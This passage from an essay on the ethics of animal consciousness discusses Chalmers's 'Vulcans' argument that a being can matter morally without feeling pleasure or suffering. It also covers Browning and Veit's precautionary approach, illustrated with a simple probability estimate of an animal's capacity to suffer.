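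Chalmers disagrees that a being must be capable of pleasure or suffering to matter morally. In *Reality+* (2022) he imagines "Vulcans", who are conscious and intelligent but never feel pleasure, pain or any other emotion. He thinks it would be clearly wrong to kill one for a trivial reason. The example is persuasive, but killing Vulcans may seem wrong because they think and have projects that death would cut short. A creature aware only of surfaces has no projects. Even if any experience has a little value in itself, it is hard to say what treating such a creature well would involve, since nothing would feel better or worse to it.

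Browning and Veit recommend taking precautions against causing harm before the science is certain. For that purpose, the chance that an animal can suffer matters more than the chance that it is aware of surfaces. If avoidance raised the chance of such awareness to 21%, and a third of the animals with it could also suffer, the chance of suffering would be 7%. Researchers would learn more about whether an animal can suffer by studying what it will give up to escape something harmful than by counting how often it avoids a wall.
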